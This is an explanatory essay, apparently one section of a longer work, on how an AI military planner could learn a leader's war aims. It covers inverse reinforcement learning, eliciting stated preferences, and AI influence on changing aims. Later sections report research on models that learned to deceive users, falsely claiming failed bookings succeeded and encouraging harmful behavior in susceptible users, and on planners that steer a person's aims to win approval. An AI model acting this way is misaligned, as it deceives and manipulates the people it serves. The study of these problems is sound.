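If the ally had allowed her to shell back 95 percent of the time, the limit wouldn't have affected her and the AI would have correctly inferred a difference of 2. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that each active limit, meaning one a person has reached, enlarges the set of reward functions that fit the behavior. So an AI learns most about a leader's aims from decisions in which she had room to do more and chose not to. Such decisions may be rare in a war, when leaders are often short of troops, money, time or political support.

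An AI learns even less about how much a leader values outcomes that never happen. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a very general class of problems, that one can change the rewards for events that never occur under the observed behavior without changing that behavior. While the ban lasts, X never governs Keld's capital, so her choices are compatible with any value she might place on governing it.

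### Does she want the treaty or the talks?

Choices can be ambiguous even when a leader has no constraints. Suppose a president can offer talks, which have a 50 percent chance of producing a treaty, or bomb, which never produces one. She values a treaty at 10 points and bombing at 3. Offering talks is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points to her, so she usually offers them.

An AI could instead give her 5 points for offering talks and nothing for a treaty. This scoring predicts the same choices, including how often she deviates and bombs. But if the chance of a treaty falls to 10 percent, talks are worth only 1 point to a president who wants a treaty, and she will usually bomb. The AI would still predict that she offers talks, because it treated talks as her aim when they were only a way to get a treaty.

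Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the general result, which the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established in 2002. If an AI knows how the world works and how much the person discounts the future, two reward functions produce the same noisy choices exactly when they differ in this way:

new reward = old reward + Φ(current situation) − β × average Φ(next situation)

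Here Φ assigns a number to each situation, and β is the discount factor, which measures how much the person cares about later rewards. In the example, β is 1, and Φ is −10 once there is a treaty and 0 otherwise. Computer scientists call this change potential shaping. More data of the same kind can't remove the ambiguity, because both reward functions would fit that data too.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an AI can be sure of predicting behavior under new constraints and in a world that works slightly differently only if it has learned the reward function up to a constant, meaning that every score may be off by the same amount. An AI that watches one person in one setting can't learn the reward function that precisely without restrictions on what the function might look like.

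An AI can identify the reward exactly if it knows in advance that the reward depends on a few features, such as territory held and soldiers lost, and if no combination of those features could imitate a limit or a potential-shaping change. But to separate X from Y this way, someone would have to assume from the start that presidents don't care about escalation in itself, which is most of what the AI was supposed to find out.

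### Leaders who choose badly

All these results assume that a leader tends to choose what she rates highly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an AI could learn without that assumption. The AI then has to infer both the person's reward function and the decision procedure, including any biases, that turns it into action.

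They prove that every reward function fits every possible pattern of behavior, given a suitable decision procedure. The proof takes one line, because the procedure can ignore the reward function and do whatever the person did. Other examples are less trivial because the procedure does use the reward function. If the signs of Y's scores are reversed, so that withdrawing is worth 0, holding −5 and escalating −3, and she always picks the lowest score, she still holds. If holding becomes impossible, both the real Y and the reversed one escalate. The two will make the same choice from any set of options, so watching more choices can't tell them apart.

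Scientists usually choose between such rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and the reversed Y needs a program about as long as the real one. The simplest explanations, such as that Y values nothing and just happens to act this way, are useless. A realistic account of her hopes, fears and misjudgments needs a longer program. This part of the argument is less rigorous, because program length depends on the programming language, and they can argue only about languages that seem reasonable.

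Nobody advising Y would believe that she is trying to get the worst result available. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that her advisers can't rule this out by watching her choices alone. The advisers must also rely on "normative assumptions", such as the assumption that people mostly pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must share many of these assumptions, and a programmer could try to build them into an AI.

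Milder cases are more troubling because people disagree about them. Suppose President Z would, on reflection, score withdrawing at 6, holding at 5 and escalating at 3. But 5,000 soldiers have died for the dam, and when she has to decide, withdrawing feels 2 points worse, so she holds, like Y. One adviser might say Z is making a sunk-cost error and would be grateful for help in leaving. Another might say honoring the dead is one of her values. If Z feels this way at every decision, watching her longer won't settle the argument, and the two views call for opposite plans.

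### What would narrow the answers

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews how economists and computer scientists have studied this problem. Suppose a leader might face ten situations with three options in each. A perfect record of how often she picks each option supplies 20 independent numbers. By the paper's formula, her rewards, her beliefs about what each option leads to and her discount factor together contain 321 unknowns. The AI needs assumptions or other evidence to make up the difference.

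An AI can tell aims from constraints much more easily if it sees the same leader under different conditions. If parliament lifts the ban, the AI can tell X from Y at once. If the chance of a treaty falls, a president who wants a treaty behaves differently from one who merely likes offering talks. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that an AI can identify someone's rewards up to a constant by watching them in two environments that work differently enough.

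But this method of separating aims from constraints works only if the person's aims, and so her reward function, are the same in both environments, which is doubtful for leaders. When parliament lifts the ban, Y's generals will probably bring her a plan for taking the capital. If the plan raises her score for escalating from 3 to 8, she will march, and the AI will wrongly conclude that she had wanted the capital all along.

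An AI can also learn from a leader's inconsistency. If Y always held, it would learn only that she prefers holding to the alternatives. Under the standard model of noisy choice, she holds about 88 percent of the time, escalates 12 percent and withdraws less than 1 percent. The AI can use these frequencies to work out the gaps between her scores. X never escalates while the ban lasts, so an AI could tell the two apart by waiting for an escalation. But it couldn't tell a ban from a very strong dislike of escalating, because with a penalty of 13 points on escalation and no ban, X would escalate only about once in 22,000 decisions.

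It is unclear what counts as noise in a president's decisions. Economists usually attribute it to considerations known to the person but not the observer, while computer scientists often model it as a preference for varied behavior. Kang shows that, with suitable settings, the two models predict exactly the same data. Most of the methods also assume that the hidden considerations are independent from one decision to the next, which Rawat and Rust call a restrictive assumption made for ease of computation. The assumption fits poorly if a secret intelligence report worries a president for six months, because the same hidden concern could affect many of her decisions.

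### Fixing one unknown to find another

If the AI knows the constraints, it can avoid treating options X didn't have as options she rejected. It still can't tell how much she would like to escalate, but it knows that her not escalating isn't evidence of reluctance. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a flexible reward function, which is meant to represent what people want, can also end up reflecting unavailable options and errors in the data. An AI that didn't know a bridge was closed might conclude that drivers dislike it, and wrongly predict that they would avoid it after it reopened.

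Researchers have also tried the reverse, assuming they know the reward and inferring the constraints. If drivers want to reach a town quickly and none takes the shortest road, something probably blocks it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that these methods generally treat the reward as known because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behavior. That assumption is reasonable for drivers whose destination is known, but a war leader's aims are in dispute.

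Beliefs cause a similar difficulty. X might give escalating 8 points because she values victory at 20 and thinks the march has a 40 percent chance of success, or because she values victory at 10 and thinks the chance is 80 percent. Her choices depend on the product of the value and the chance. If new intelligence halves her estimate of the chance, the AI can update the product correctly, but it won't know how much she would sacrifice for a guaranteed victory.

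Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This is a particularly bad assumption about war if wars happen partly because each side overestimates its chances. In some settings, researchers can instead assume what people want and infer their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want only to win the game, and used where they aimed their serves to infer how they thought each serve affected their chances. Researchers can't assume what a president wants from a war as safely.

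Direct evidence of beliefs would be better. In *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Tingley and Wang (2010) ran a laboratory version of an international crisis. They observed players' choices and separately asked them what kind of opponent they thought they faced, using a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. For a president, the nearest equivalent is a record of what advisers told her to expect, which historians have for Kennedy's 1961 decision on Vietnam. Such a record is imperfect evidence because a leader may not believe her briefings.

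Another common technique fixes the value of one option in every situation and measures the others against it. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the fixed option was replacement, because the analyst already knew what a new engine cost. Kang calls this a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, but Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous," because a model with the wrong fixed values can fit the data perfectly and still mispredict behavior in new circumstances. Their warning matters more for a planner, which has to predict how a leader will respond to plans she has never seen.

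Suppose an analyst scores withdrawing as 0 in every situation. This is harmless for a single decision, because only the differences between scores matter. But suppose the damage to the president's reputation makes withdrawing worth -2 now and -10 after another year of fighting. The analyst's AI would infer that she dislikes holding the dam, when she actually fears the later humiliation. If mediators then made it likely that the war would end without a withdrawal, she would be more willing to hold the dam, but the AI would still predict reluctance.

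### How conflict researchers estimate what governments want

Political scientists have a similar debate. Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, warns against confusing what governments want with the strategies they adopt in their circumstances. He imagines a company that wants protection from foreign competition. An import quota is worth 2 to it, a tariff 1 and no protection 0. The government would grant a tariff but refuse a quota, so the company asks for a tariff. Someone who saw only the request might think the company preferred a tariff to a quota.

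Frieden applies the same reasoning to Germany in the 1930s. Germany may have reacted to the European balance of power much as any country in its position would have, or its leaders may have been unusually aggressive. Scholars can't tell which is true from Germany's actions without some independent idea of what its leaders wanted. Frieden thinks the most satisfying way to get one is usually to deduce preferences from an established theory, such as the theory that companies want profits. For presidents, however, the choice of theory can determine the answer in advance. A scholar who assumes that leaders mainly want to stay in office will attribute most of their wars to domestic politics.

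The introduction to the same book, *A Strategic-Choice Approach* (Lake and Powell, 1999), deals with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by adopting the rule that when a theory fails to predict what a government does, the analyst generally questions the theory and not the decision-maker's mental abilities. Lake and Powell also hold preferences fixed within a single round of interaction. They defend these assumptions as bets that may prove useful, but acknowledge that the approach works less well when actors and their circumstances shape each other. This may happen in a long war, as leaders acquire new aims during the fighting.

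With assumptions like these, researchers can try to estimate countries' payoffs numerically. In the standard model of a crisis, one country decides whether to threaten another, and the target decides whether to resist. If it does, the first country fights or backs down. Lewis and Schultz (2003), in *Revealing Preferences*, developed a way to estimate the payoffs from the outcomes of real crises while allowing for each side's uncertainty about the other. They conclude that analysts generally need several additional restrictions to determine the payoffs.

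A country that never threatens its neighbor may be content with things as they are, may dread war, or may expect the neighbor to resist. An analyst could separate these explanations by assuming, for instance, that the military balance affects the value of fighting but not the value of peace. The estimates would then be only as reliable as that assumption, which data on crises couldn't fully test.

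The political scientists Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco have used a model of repeated disputes to estimate audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for backing down after a threat. These costs are a constraint, but the model subtracts them from the leader's payoff. When a leader refuses to back down, the analyst has to decide how much of the refusal comes from fear of the public and how much from wanting the thing in dispute. Comparing many countries and disputes can help to separate the two on average. An average for a country or a type of government is useful to a historian of crises, but a planner can't learn from it what a particular president wants from a particular war.

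### Does one leader make enough decisions?

Inverse reinforcement learning can work very well with enough data. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips on Google Maps to learn how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Many drivers face the same junction on the same day, and the map shows which roads are open to them.

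A president gives the AI far fewer decisions to learn from. Suppose the AI is watching either X, who cannot escalate, or Y, who escalates about 12 percent of the time, and has to tell which. Y has a 28 percent chance of making ten decisions in a row without escalating, and that chance falls below 5 percent only when the run reaches 24 decisions. A war leader might make 24 important decisions in a year, but the front, the allies and public opinion would keep changing, so the leader would not be facing the same decision each time.

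More ambitious learning goals require more data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a formula for how many complete sequences of decisions are enough to guarantee a good result. For a leader, a sequence would be something like a whole war. Suppose her reward depends on three features and ranges from −1 to 1, and the AI must have a 95 percent chance of finding behavior that scores within 0.1 of the best possible by her own standards. The formula gives 15,320 sequences, or 613 if an error of 0.5 is acceptable. These are worst-case guarantees, so an AI might need far fewer. But the guarantee covers only behavior under the same conditions, and the AI might still have the wrong reward function.

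Combining data from several leaders would provide more decisions but would require assuming that the leaders have something in common. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) proposes a method for people who have different preferences but share the same constraints. It groups people with similar preferences, then looks for constraints among the situations that none of them ever enters. Several American presidents with different outlooks declined to invade North Vietnam, so the method might identify a shared constraint there. But the presidents could also all have thought an invasion was a bad idea.

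It would be hard to check whether any of these methods had found a real leader's aims. The usual test is whether the AI can predict choices it hasn't yet seen. An AI that mistook the effect of a ban for a leader's aim could pass that test for as long as the ban was in force. Tran and colleagues point out that the test measures prediction, and that researchers need deliberate changes in conditions, or data with known underlying values, to test whether a method has recovered preferences. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) built a set of tests for learning constraints in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They trained artificial drivers to obey constraints they had chosen, because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers obey.

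An AI doesn't always need to know whether it is serving X or Y. Rawat and Rust report that some predictions about new circumstances are reliable even when several reward functions fit the data. As long as the ban lasts, both X and Y prefer holding the dam to withdrawing, and both would want to hold it with fewer casualties. An AI could recommend a way to do that without knowing what either leader thinks about Keld's capital. If parliament then voted to lift the ban, the AI would need evidence beyond the leader's earlier choices to know whether to prepare an invasion.

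## Would asking leaders, or reading their words, work better than watching choices?

If past choices don't show whether Marn's president wants Keld's capital, an AI planner could ask her. An honest answer might settle the question even if years of watching her would not. But she would have to know what she wants and be able to put it into words. Economists have begun to test how well people can do this for an AI, but so far only with money at stake.

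### Thirteen lotteries and a written prompt

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing, could look back at their own choices, and knew that the AI's decisions might determine their bonus. Finally, they made 13 new, similar choices.

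The researchers gave one copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 the first 13 choices and another copy the written instructions, then had both predict the new choices. The copy with the choices got 74 percent right, and the copy with the instructions got 71 percent. An AI given no information about the person got 65 percent.

Two difficult choices were enough to match the instructions, but two easy ones raised the score only to 68 percent, presumably because nearly everyone makes easy choices the same way. By the same logic, an AI would learn little from seeing Marn's president refuse a treaty that gave up the whole valley, and much more from seeing her refuse one that returned 60 percent of it.

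People's instructions did worse mainly because they left out useful information. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's 13 choices, an AI that followed them got 73 percent right, about the same as the AI that saw the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's. So it is possible to describe these preferences in words, but people found it hard.

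Prediction was hardest for people whose choices broke the standard rules of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both chances cut to a quarter, so in standard theory the preference should not change. Among people who never made such reversals, instructions and choices worked about equally well as a basis for prediction. Each reversal lowered the score by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 for choices. If leaders are as inconsistent as the experiments on politicians suggest, they may be hard to predict by either method, especially from their instructions.

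People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46 percent and instructions for 28 percent, with the rest tied. When people for whom the method made a difference were asked which AI should act for them, only 56 percent picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A president who tells her planner to follow her directive and ignore her past choices may therefore be wrong about which is the better guide.

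### What carries over from lotteries to war

The experiment favored choices in one respect, because it counted a prediction as right when it matched what the person later chose. If someone wrote that he wanted to take more risks and then lost his nerve, the experiment would count his instructions as misleading, even if they described what he wanted better than his choices did. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when words and choices conflict. One example is President Z, who on reflection would leave the dam but stays because of the soldiers who died for it.

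Choices between lotteries are also easier to interpret than a leader's choices. The AI saw every prize and probability, and participants were free to pick either option. A president's choice also depends on what she expects to happen and what she dares to do, so an AI would learn much less about her from two decisions, or even thirteen. She would probably write better instructions than the participants did, because she would have more time and a staff to help. The three-point advantage for choices could easily disappear or reverse.

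Leaders would probably have trouble writing instructions too. Most people left out useful information even when describing how they feel about gambling for small sums, and it is much harder to describe what one wants from a war.

An AI planner would normally have both a president's words and her record, and would have to decide what to do when they conflicted. Ellis and Huang gave some AIs both kinds of information. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49 percent. A president's plan might therefore depend partly on which company's model her army used.

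### The aims people forget to mention

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) studied how much people leave out when they list what they want from a decision. In one study, 28 business students seeking summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, and the researchers encouraged them to consult other people. From a list of 29 possible objectives, the students then checked an average of 14.8 that mattered to them, of which 7.9 had been missing from their own lists. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missing objectives 6.8 and the ones they had thought of 7.4. In another study, 35 percent of 70 executives studying part-time for a business degree had failed to list the objective they later ranked first.

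The same thing happened in a real company. Ralph Keeney, one of the three researchers, interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software for about an hour each about what the new company should achieve. He combined their answers into 39 objectives, and the executives agreed that the full list expressed the company's aims. On average, each executive had mentioned only 36 percent of the objectives.

Donald Trump's four objectives for the Iran war may have had a gap of this kind, since they did not include keeping the Strait of Hormuz open. But the students in these studies may have begun to care about the extra objectives when they saw the list, rather than having forgotten them. They gave a rating of only 2.9 to an objective that the researchers had slipped in as a check, so they probably weren't carelessly endorsing everything they saw. That doesn't show that they had cared about the other objectives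 beforehand.

A follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), tested several ways to get longer lists from 295 business students, who had begun with 6.4 objectives on average. Students who were only asked to review their lists added 0.55. Those who read that people usually miss about half of their important objectives added 2.77, and those who were also asked for at least nine more added 4.87. The students rated the additions as highly as their original objectives.

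In a separate experiment, students who saw four sample objectives before writing their own overlooked, on average, 10.8 of the objectives they later called relevant, compared with 7.9 for students who started with a blank page. So an AI planner shouldn't begin by asking a president whether she wants a specific outcome, such as a change of government.

### An interview with Marn's president

Keeney's method, value-focused thinking, starts with what people want and leaves the options for later. An AI planner could combine his Seagate interviews with the lessons of the follow-up roughly like this:

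1. **Ask an open question.** Before showing any plans, the AI asks the president what she hopes the war will achieve. She wants a secure water supply, an end to the shelling from the ridge and a new government in Keld.
2. **Ask for more.** The AI tells her that people usually miss about half of their objectives and asks for at least three others. She adds low casualties, an end to the fighting before winter and the return of refugees to the valley.
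3. **Go through the people affected.** The AI asks what she wants for the army, the ally, Keld's people and herself. Keeney asked the executives about their personal objectives too. She adds keeping the alliance and, after a pause, winning the election.
4. **Ask why each objective matters.** She wants the shelling to stop because it could break the dam, so this is a means to a secure water supply.
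5. **Send it back.** The AI draws a diagram showing which objectives serve which others, and she corrects it a few days later.

The fourth step can help the AI tell whether she wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else, which watching her choices can't. Suppose she says she wants a new government in Keld because the present one would break any treaty. Then the new government is a means, and inspectors at the dam might serve her just as well. If she says that Keld's people deserve better rulers, she wants the new government at least partly for its own sake. She might march on the capital for either reason. She may have just made up her explanation, but the AI can test it with further questions.

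The list still doesn't tell a planner how much of one thing she would give up for another. Percentages like John McNaughton's wouldn't either, unless the AI first states the range that each one covers. Suppose the available plans would leave between a 60 and a 10 percent chance that Keld cuts off the water within ten years, and would cost between zero and 4,000 soldiers' lives. The president gives 100 points to moving from the worst to the best result on water, and 40 to moving from the worst to the best on deaths. If every step within a range counts equally, then:

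- cutting the risk to the water by one percentage point is worth 100 / 50 = 2 points
- avoiding 1,000 deaths is worth 40 / 4 = 10 points

By these numbers, she would accept up to 1,000 deaths to cut the risk by five percentage points. The AI can check this by offering her a choice between two plans, one of which would cause 1,000 more deaths but cut the risk by ten percentage points more. That plan gains 20 points for the lower risk and loses 10 for the extra deaths, so she should prefer it. If she rejects it, her choice conflicts with her points, and the AI should tell her so and ask again. Such conflicts are likely, judging by the study of highway safety programs.

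### When an answer is not a preference

AI companies already depend heavily on asking people what they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these ratings don't express preferences at all. They sort responses into four categories, which would also apply to a president's answers:

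| Category | What it is | How it might look in Marn |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view but answers anyway | She picks a city for the peace talks at random |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view from whatever the question brings to mind | She names the share of the valley she would accept |
| Measurement artifact | The answer reflects a fault in the process | She misreads the map |
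| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though perhaps not a fully formed one | She wants the capital to have water |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency to tell these apart. A researcher can ask the same question again later, reword it, change the order of the options, or compare a person's answers to different questions about the same value.

They applied the first two tests to existing data. In one dataset, a person had rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the AI says hello back, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, people had rated how harmful requests to an AI were. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a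 differently worded request for much the same thing.

The less consistent half of the raters judged requests to be about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, which suggests that such errors are not random and would not mostly cancel out in a large group. For 18.6 percent of the requests, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

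This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right. Someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will look consistent, which might explain part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues also say it is an open question whether dropping inconsistent raters would produce a better AI. Still, their result shows that deciding whose answers count as preferences can change the outcome, which matters if an AI planner is combining the views of a president and her ministers.

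The tests would be harder to run on a president, who will remember what she said about a ceasefire in March and may repeat it in May to look steady. The raters probably didn't notice that they were seeing the same greeting again. Consistent answers also don't establish what people mean by a word. Two ministers could say every month that they want a "secure" valley, when one means a valley with inspectors and the other a valley with an army.

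### Models of particular people

In the Moment, a program of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is the most serious public attempt to fit a military AI to individual decision-makers. DARPA (2022) planned to start with small-unit medical triage, in which medics must decide whom to treat first and experts often disagree. The program describes each decision-maker by a few attributes, such as how strongly they favor members of their own unit, or patients who aren't to blame for what happened.

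*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes a language model that scores each option on the attributes and a simple calculation that picks the option closest to the person's own profile. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example from a similar system, in which a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. The unadjusted AI treats the thief first, but an AI set to weigh moral merit treats the other person first.

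In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report that 64 military medical staff preferred an AI adjusted to decide as they would over an unadjusted one 85 percent of the time. But the correlation between how closely an AI matched a person and how much the person trusted it was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. People may also trust an AI that shares their habits even if it is no better at getting them what they want.

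The approach assumes that the attributes are stable. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) describe a medic who first treats the patients with the best odds and later turns to the more critical ones. They attribute both choices to one unchanging value, the wish to save as many lives as possible. That is plausible, but if every change in behavior can count as the same value in a new context, it is hard to tell when a value has changed. They also estimated that an accurate profile requires 30 to 50 test decisions per person in each scenario, but they used fewer. A president would have to respond to dozens of invented crises, and the resulting profile would describe how she makes decisions more than what she wants from a particular war. The program has moved on to cybersecurity and has published no results on political leaders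 or war aims.

Intelligence agencies model leaders who won't agree to be tested. CSIS's *Intelligence Advantage* says that Jimmy Carter studied CIA profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat before their 1978 summit, and later said the profiles had strengthened his resolve to seek a full treaty. *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (The Star, 2025, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that the agency has since built a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. An official praised how quickly and cheaply the CIA had built it, but the agency has published no figures on how often it correctly predicts what leaders do.

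Such a chatbot can draw on far more of a leader's words than an analyst could read. It can also use the meaning of those words, which the verb counts in operational code analysis largely leave out. But if asked for the least a president would accept, it would probably give a fluent answer even if she had not decided. For example, a chatbot imitating Robert McNamara in July 1965 might have stated a minimum for Vietnam, although McNamara apparently had none at the time.

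### Reasons to be vague

Leaders also have good reasons to mislead anyone who is modeling them. A Belfer Center essay on AI versions of world leaders suggests that if the models made countries predictable, leaders might adopt new and possibly dangerous behavior to hide their intentions and become unpredictable again.

A president might be vague even with her own AI planner. Suppose she would settle for 40 percent of the valley and Keld's leader would give up as much as 60. If neither knows the other's limit, they might agree on 50. If her answer to the AI leaks, Keld can offer 40 and wait, so she would lose a tenth of the valley by being candid. She also needs her cabinet's support. Ministers who want the water and ministers who want Keld's government gone can all support a war for "lasting security", but a precise list of aims might split them.

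She could also distort her answers to get the plans she wants, much as generals inflate their troop requests. A president who thinks her planner accepts casualties too readily might exaggerate how much she minds them. The participants in the lottery experiment had no such motive, because they earned more if the AI learned their preferences accurately.

Choices are harder to fake than words because they have consequences. Marn's president can demand the whole valley without losing anything, but refusing an offer of 55 percent means at least another month of war. Even so, she might refuse it in the hope of getting 60, and an AI that took the refusal at face value would overestimate what she needs. An AI she trusted could ask why she refused, and she would have less reason to mislead it if she were sure nobody else would ever read the answer.

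## What should an AI planner serve if its own advice shapes the aims?

An AI planner can try to learn what a leader wants by watching her, questioning her and reading her words. But if she forms her aims partly by looking at her options, a planner that writes those options helps create the aims it then has to follow. Human staffs influence presidents in the same way, but a planner trained to earn approval would systematically learn what earns it.

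### A briefing that changes the war

Suppose Marn's army holds the dam, and in March the president says the war is for a settlement that secures the water. Her AI planner then gives her a briefing, which accurately reports that Keld is building long-range missiles. The briefing includes a map of 40 arms factories and a chart of how many her air force could destroy each week, but only one line about the settlement. By April she says the war is about making Keld too weak to threaten anyone.

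She rates the planner's work each month from 0 to 10. Bombing produces visible results quickly, while progress toward a settlement is slow.

| | A month of work toward a settlement | A month of bombing factories |
|---|---|---|
| By her March aim | 3 | 1 |
| By her April aim | 2 | 8 |

If the planner leaves her aim alone and works toward a settlement for six months, it earns 6 × 3 = 18 points of approval. If it gives the briefing and starts bombing, she rates the first month at 1, because she still wants the settlement, and each of the next five at 8, which gives 1 + 5 × 8 = 41 points. Judged by the aim she held in March, the six months of bombing are worth only 6 points. Training that rewards approval would still favor the briefing, because it earns more approval, even if the planner did not intend to manipulate her.

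The example is an application of a model by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. In this model, the person's reward function depends on her state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change her state of mind as well as the world. An AI that maximizes approval month by month is maximizing:

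total = March's result by March's aim + April's result by April's aim + …

In the paper's example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. From the third showing onward, his ratings add up to a positive total, so the AI gains by converting him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions, where a person who changes to the second can't change back. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the change than she could ever be before it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

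Planning less far ahead can sometimes stop a planner from steering a leader's aims. Over one month, Marn's planner would earn 3 points by leaving the president alone and 1 by steering her. Over two months, it would earn 6 points by leaving her alone and 9 by steering her. But planning only for the short term can also cause bad influence, as when a website shows clickbait that gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later.

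The model can't be used to tell manipulation from education. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can make the AI's influence look desirable. For example, if Keld's missiles are a grave danger, the president may have needed this briefing, but the numbers in the table would be the same.

### Eight definitions of an aligned AI

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define what an AI should maximize when a person's preferences can change.

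| Definition | What the AI's work has to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The preferences she has at each moment | Rewards steering her toward preferences that are easy to satisfy |
| Final reward | The preferences she ends up with | Ignores any objections she had along the way |
| Initial reward | The preferences she started with | Can lock her into them |
| Natural shifts | The preferences she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
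| Constrained real-time reward | Her current preferences, without changing how they develop | Often leaves the AI doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her current preferences, one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences she could come to have, each of which must rate the AI at least as good as no AI | Often permits only inaction |

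They found that every definition either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. Their toy examples prove that these failures are possible but don't show how common they are. But they also assumed that the AI knew all of the person's possible preferences and how those would change, which a real planner would have to learn.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that models learn to exploit approval. The researchers trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a flight booking failed, the model learned to claim that it had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behavior in the users who rewarded this, even when they were only 2 percent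 of users, and to behave normally with everyone else. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

These experiments show that a model can learn to game approval, but no real person's values changed in them, so they don't show that it could change a president's war aims. They do suggest that testing a planner on a few typical officers could miss how it treats an unusually suggestible one.

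### Hold to the aim stated at the outset

A planner that had to serve the president's March aim would gain nothing by giving the briefing, because bombing would score 6 points instead of 18. Parliament and the public would also know which aim they had agreed to fight for.

But the missiles are real, and the president hadn't considered them when she stated her aim. The planner could try to work out what she would have wanted in March if she had known about them. That is reasonable if the news only affects how to get the water settlement, but it doesn't help much if the news raises a question she had never thought about, such as how much a safer Marn is worth compared with a secure water supply.

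An AI can also slow down a change that a person needs to make. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose personal AIs pull them toward the values they used to hold while the world changes at a steady speed. For one person and one AI, the person's values end up behind by:

lag = (*α* + *λ*) / (*λ* × *w*) × speed of change

Here *α* is the strength of the AI's pull, *λ* is how fast the AI updates its picture of the person, and *w* is how fast the person learns from circumstances. With the paper's default values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the person is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the AI's pull. The lag grows without limit as *λ* approaches zero, which is the case of a planner fixed on March.

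This result depends on the assumption that circumstances call for a particular set of values and that people left alone move toward it. In a war, they may move toward revenge instead. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the AI's influence when a person's values are far from what circumstances require. But to do that for Marn's president, the planner would need to know what she ought to want.

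Serving the original aim can even make a leader miserable. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there. A leader who dreams of governing a conquered country could end up just as miserable, and so could the people she governs.

### Follow what she wants now

The president is still the elected leader in April. If the planner overrode her orders because of the aims she held in March, it would be making a political decision that belongs to her. Leaders also often have good reasons to change their aims during a war.

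But this rule rewards the planner for changing her aim through its briefing. Once she wants to weaken Keld, five months of bombing earns 40 points, while the same time spent working toward a settlement earns 10. She would be pleased with the planner and have little reason to question it. Tomašev and colleagues call a similar situation a trust trap, in which people keep relying on an AI because it agrees with them, even though both have lost touch with their circumstances.

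A planner that had to follow the leader's current aim, and was forbidden to change it, couldn't tell her about the missiles if that report alone would change her aim.

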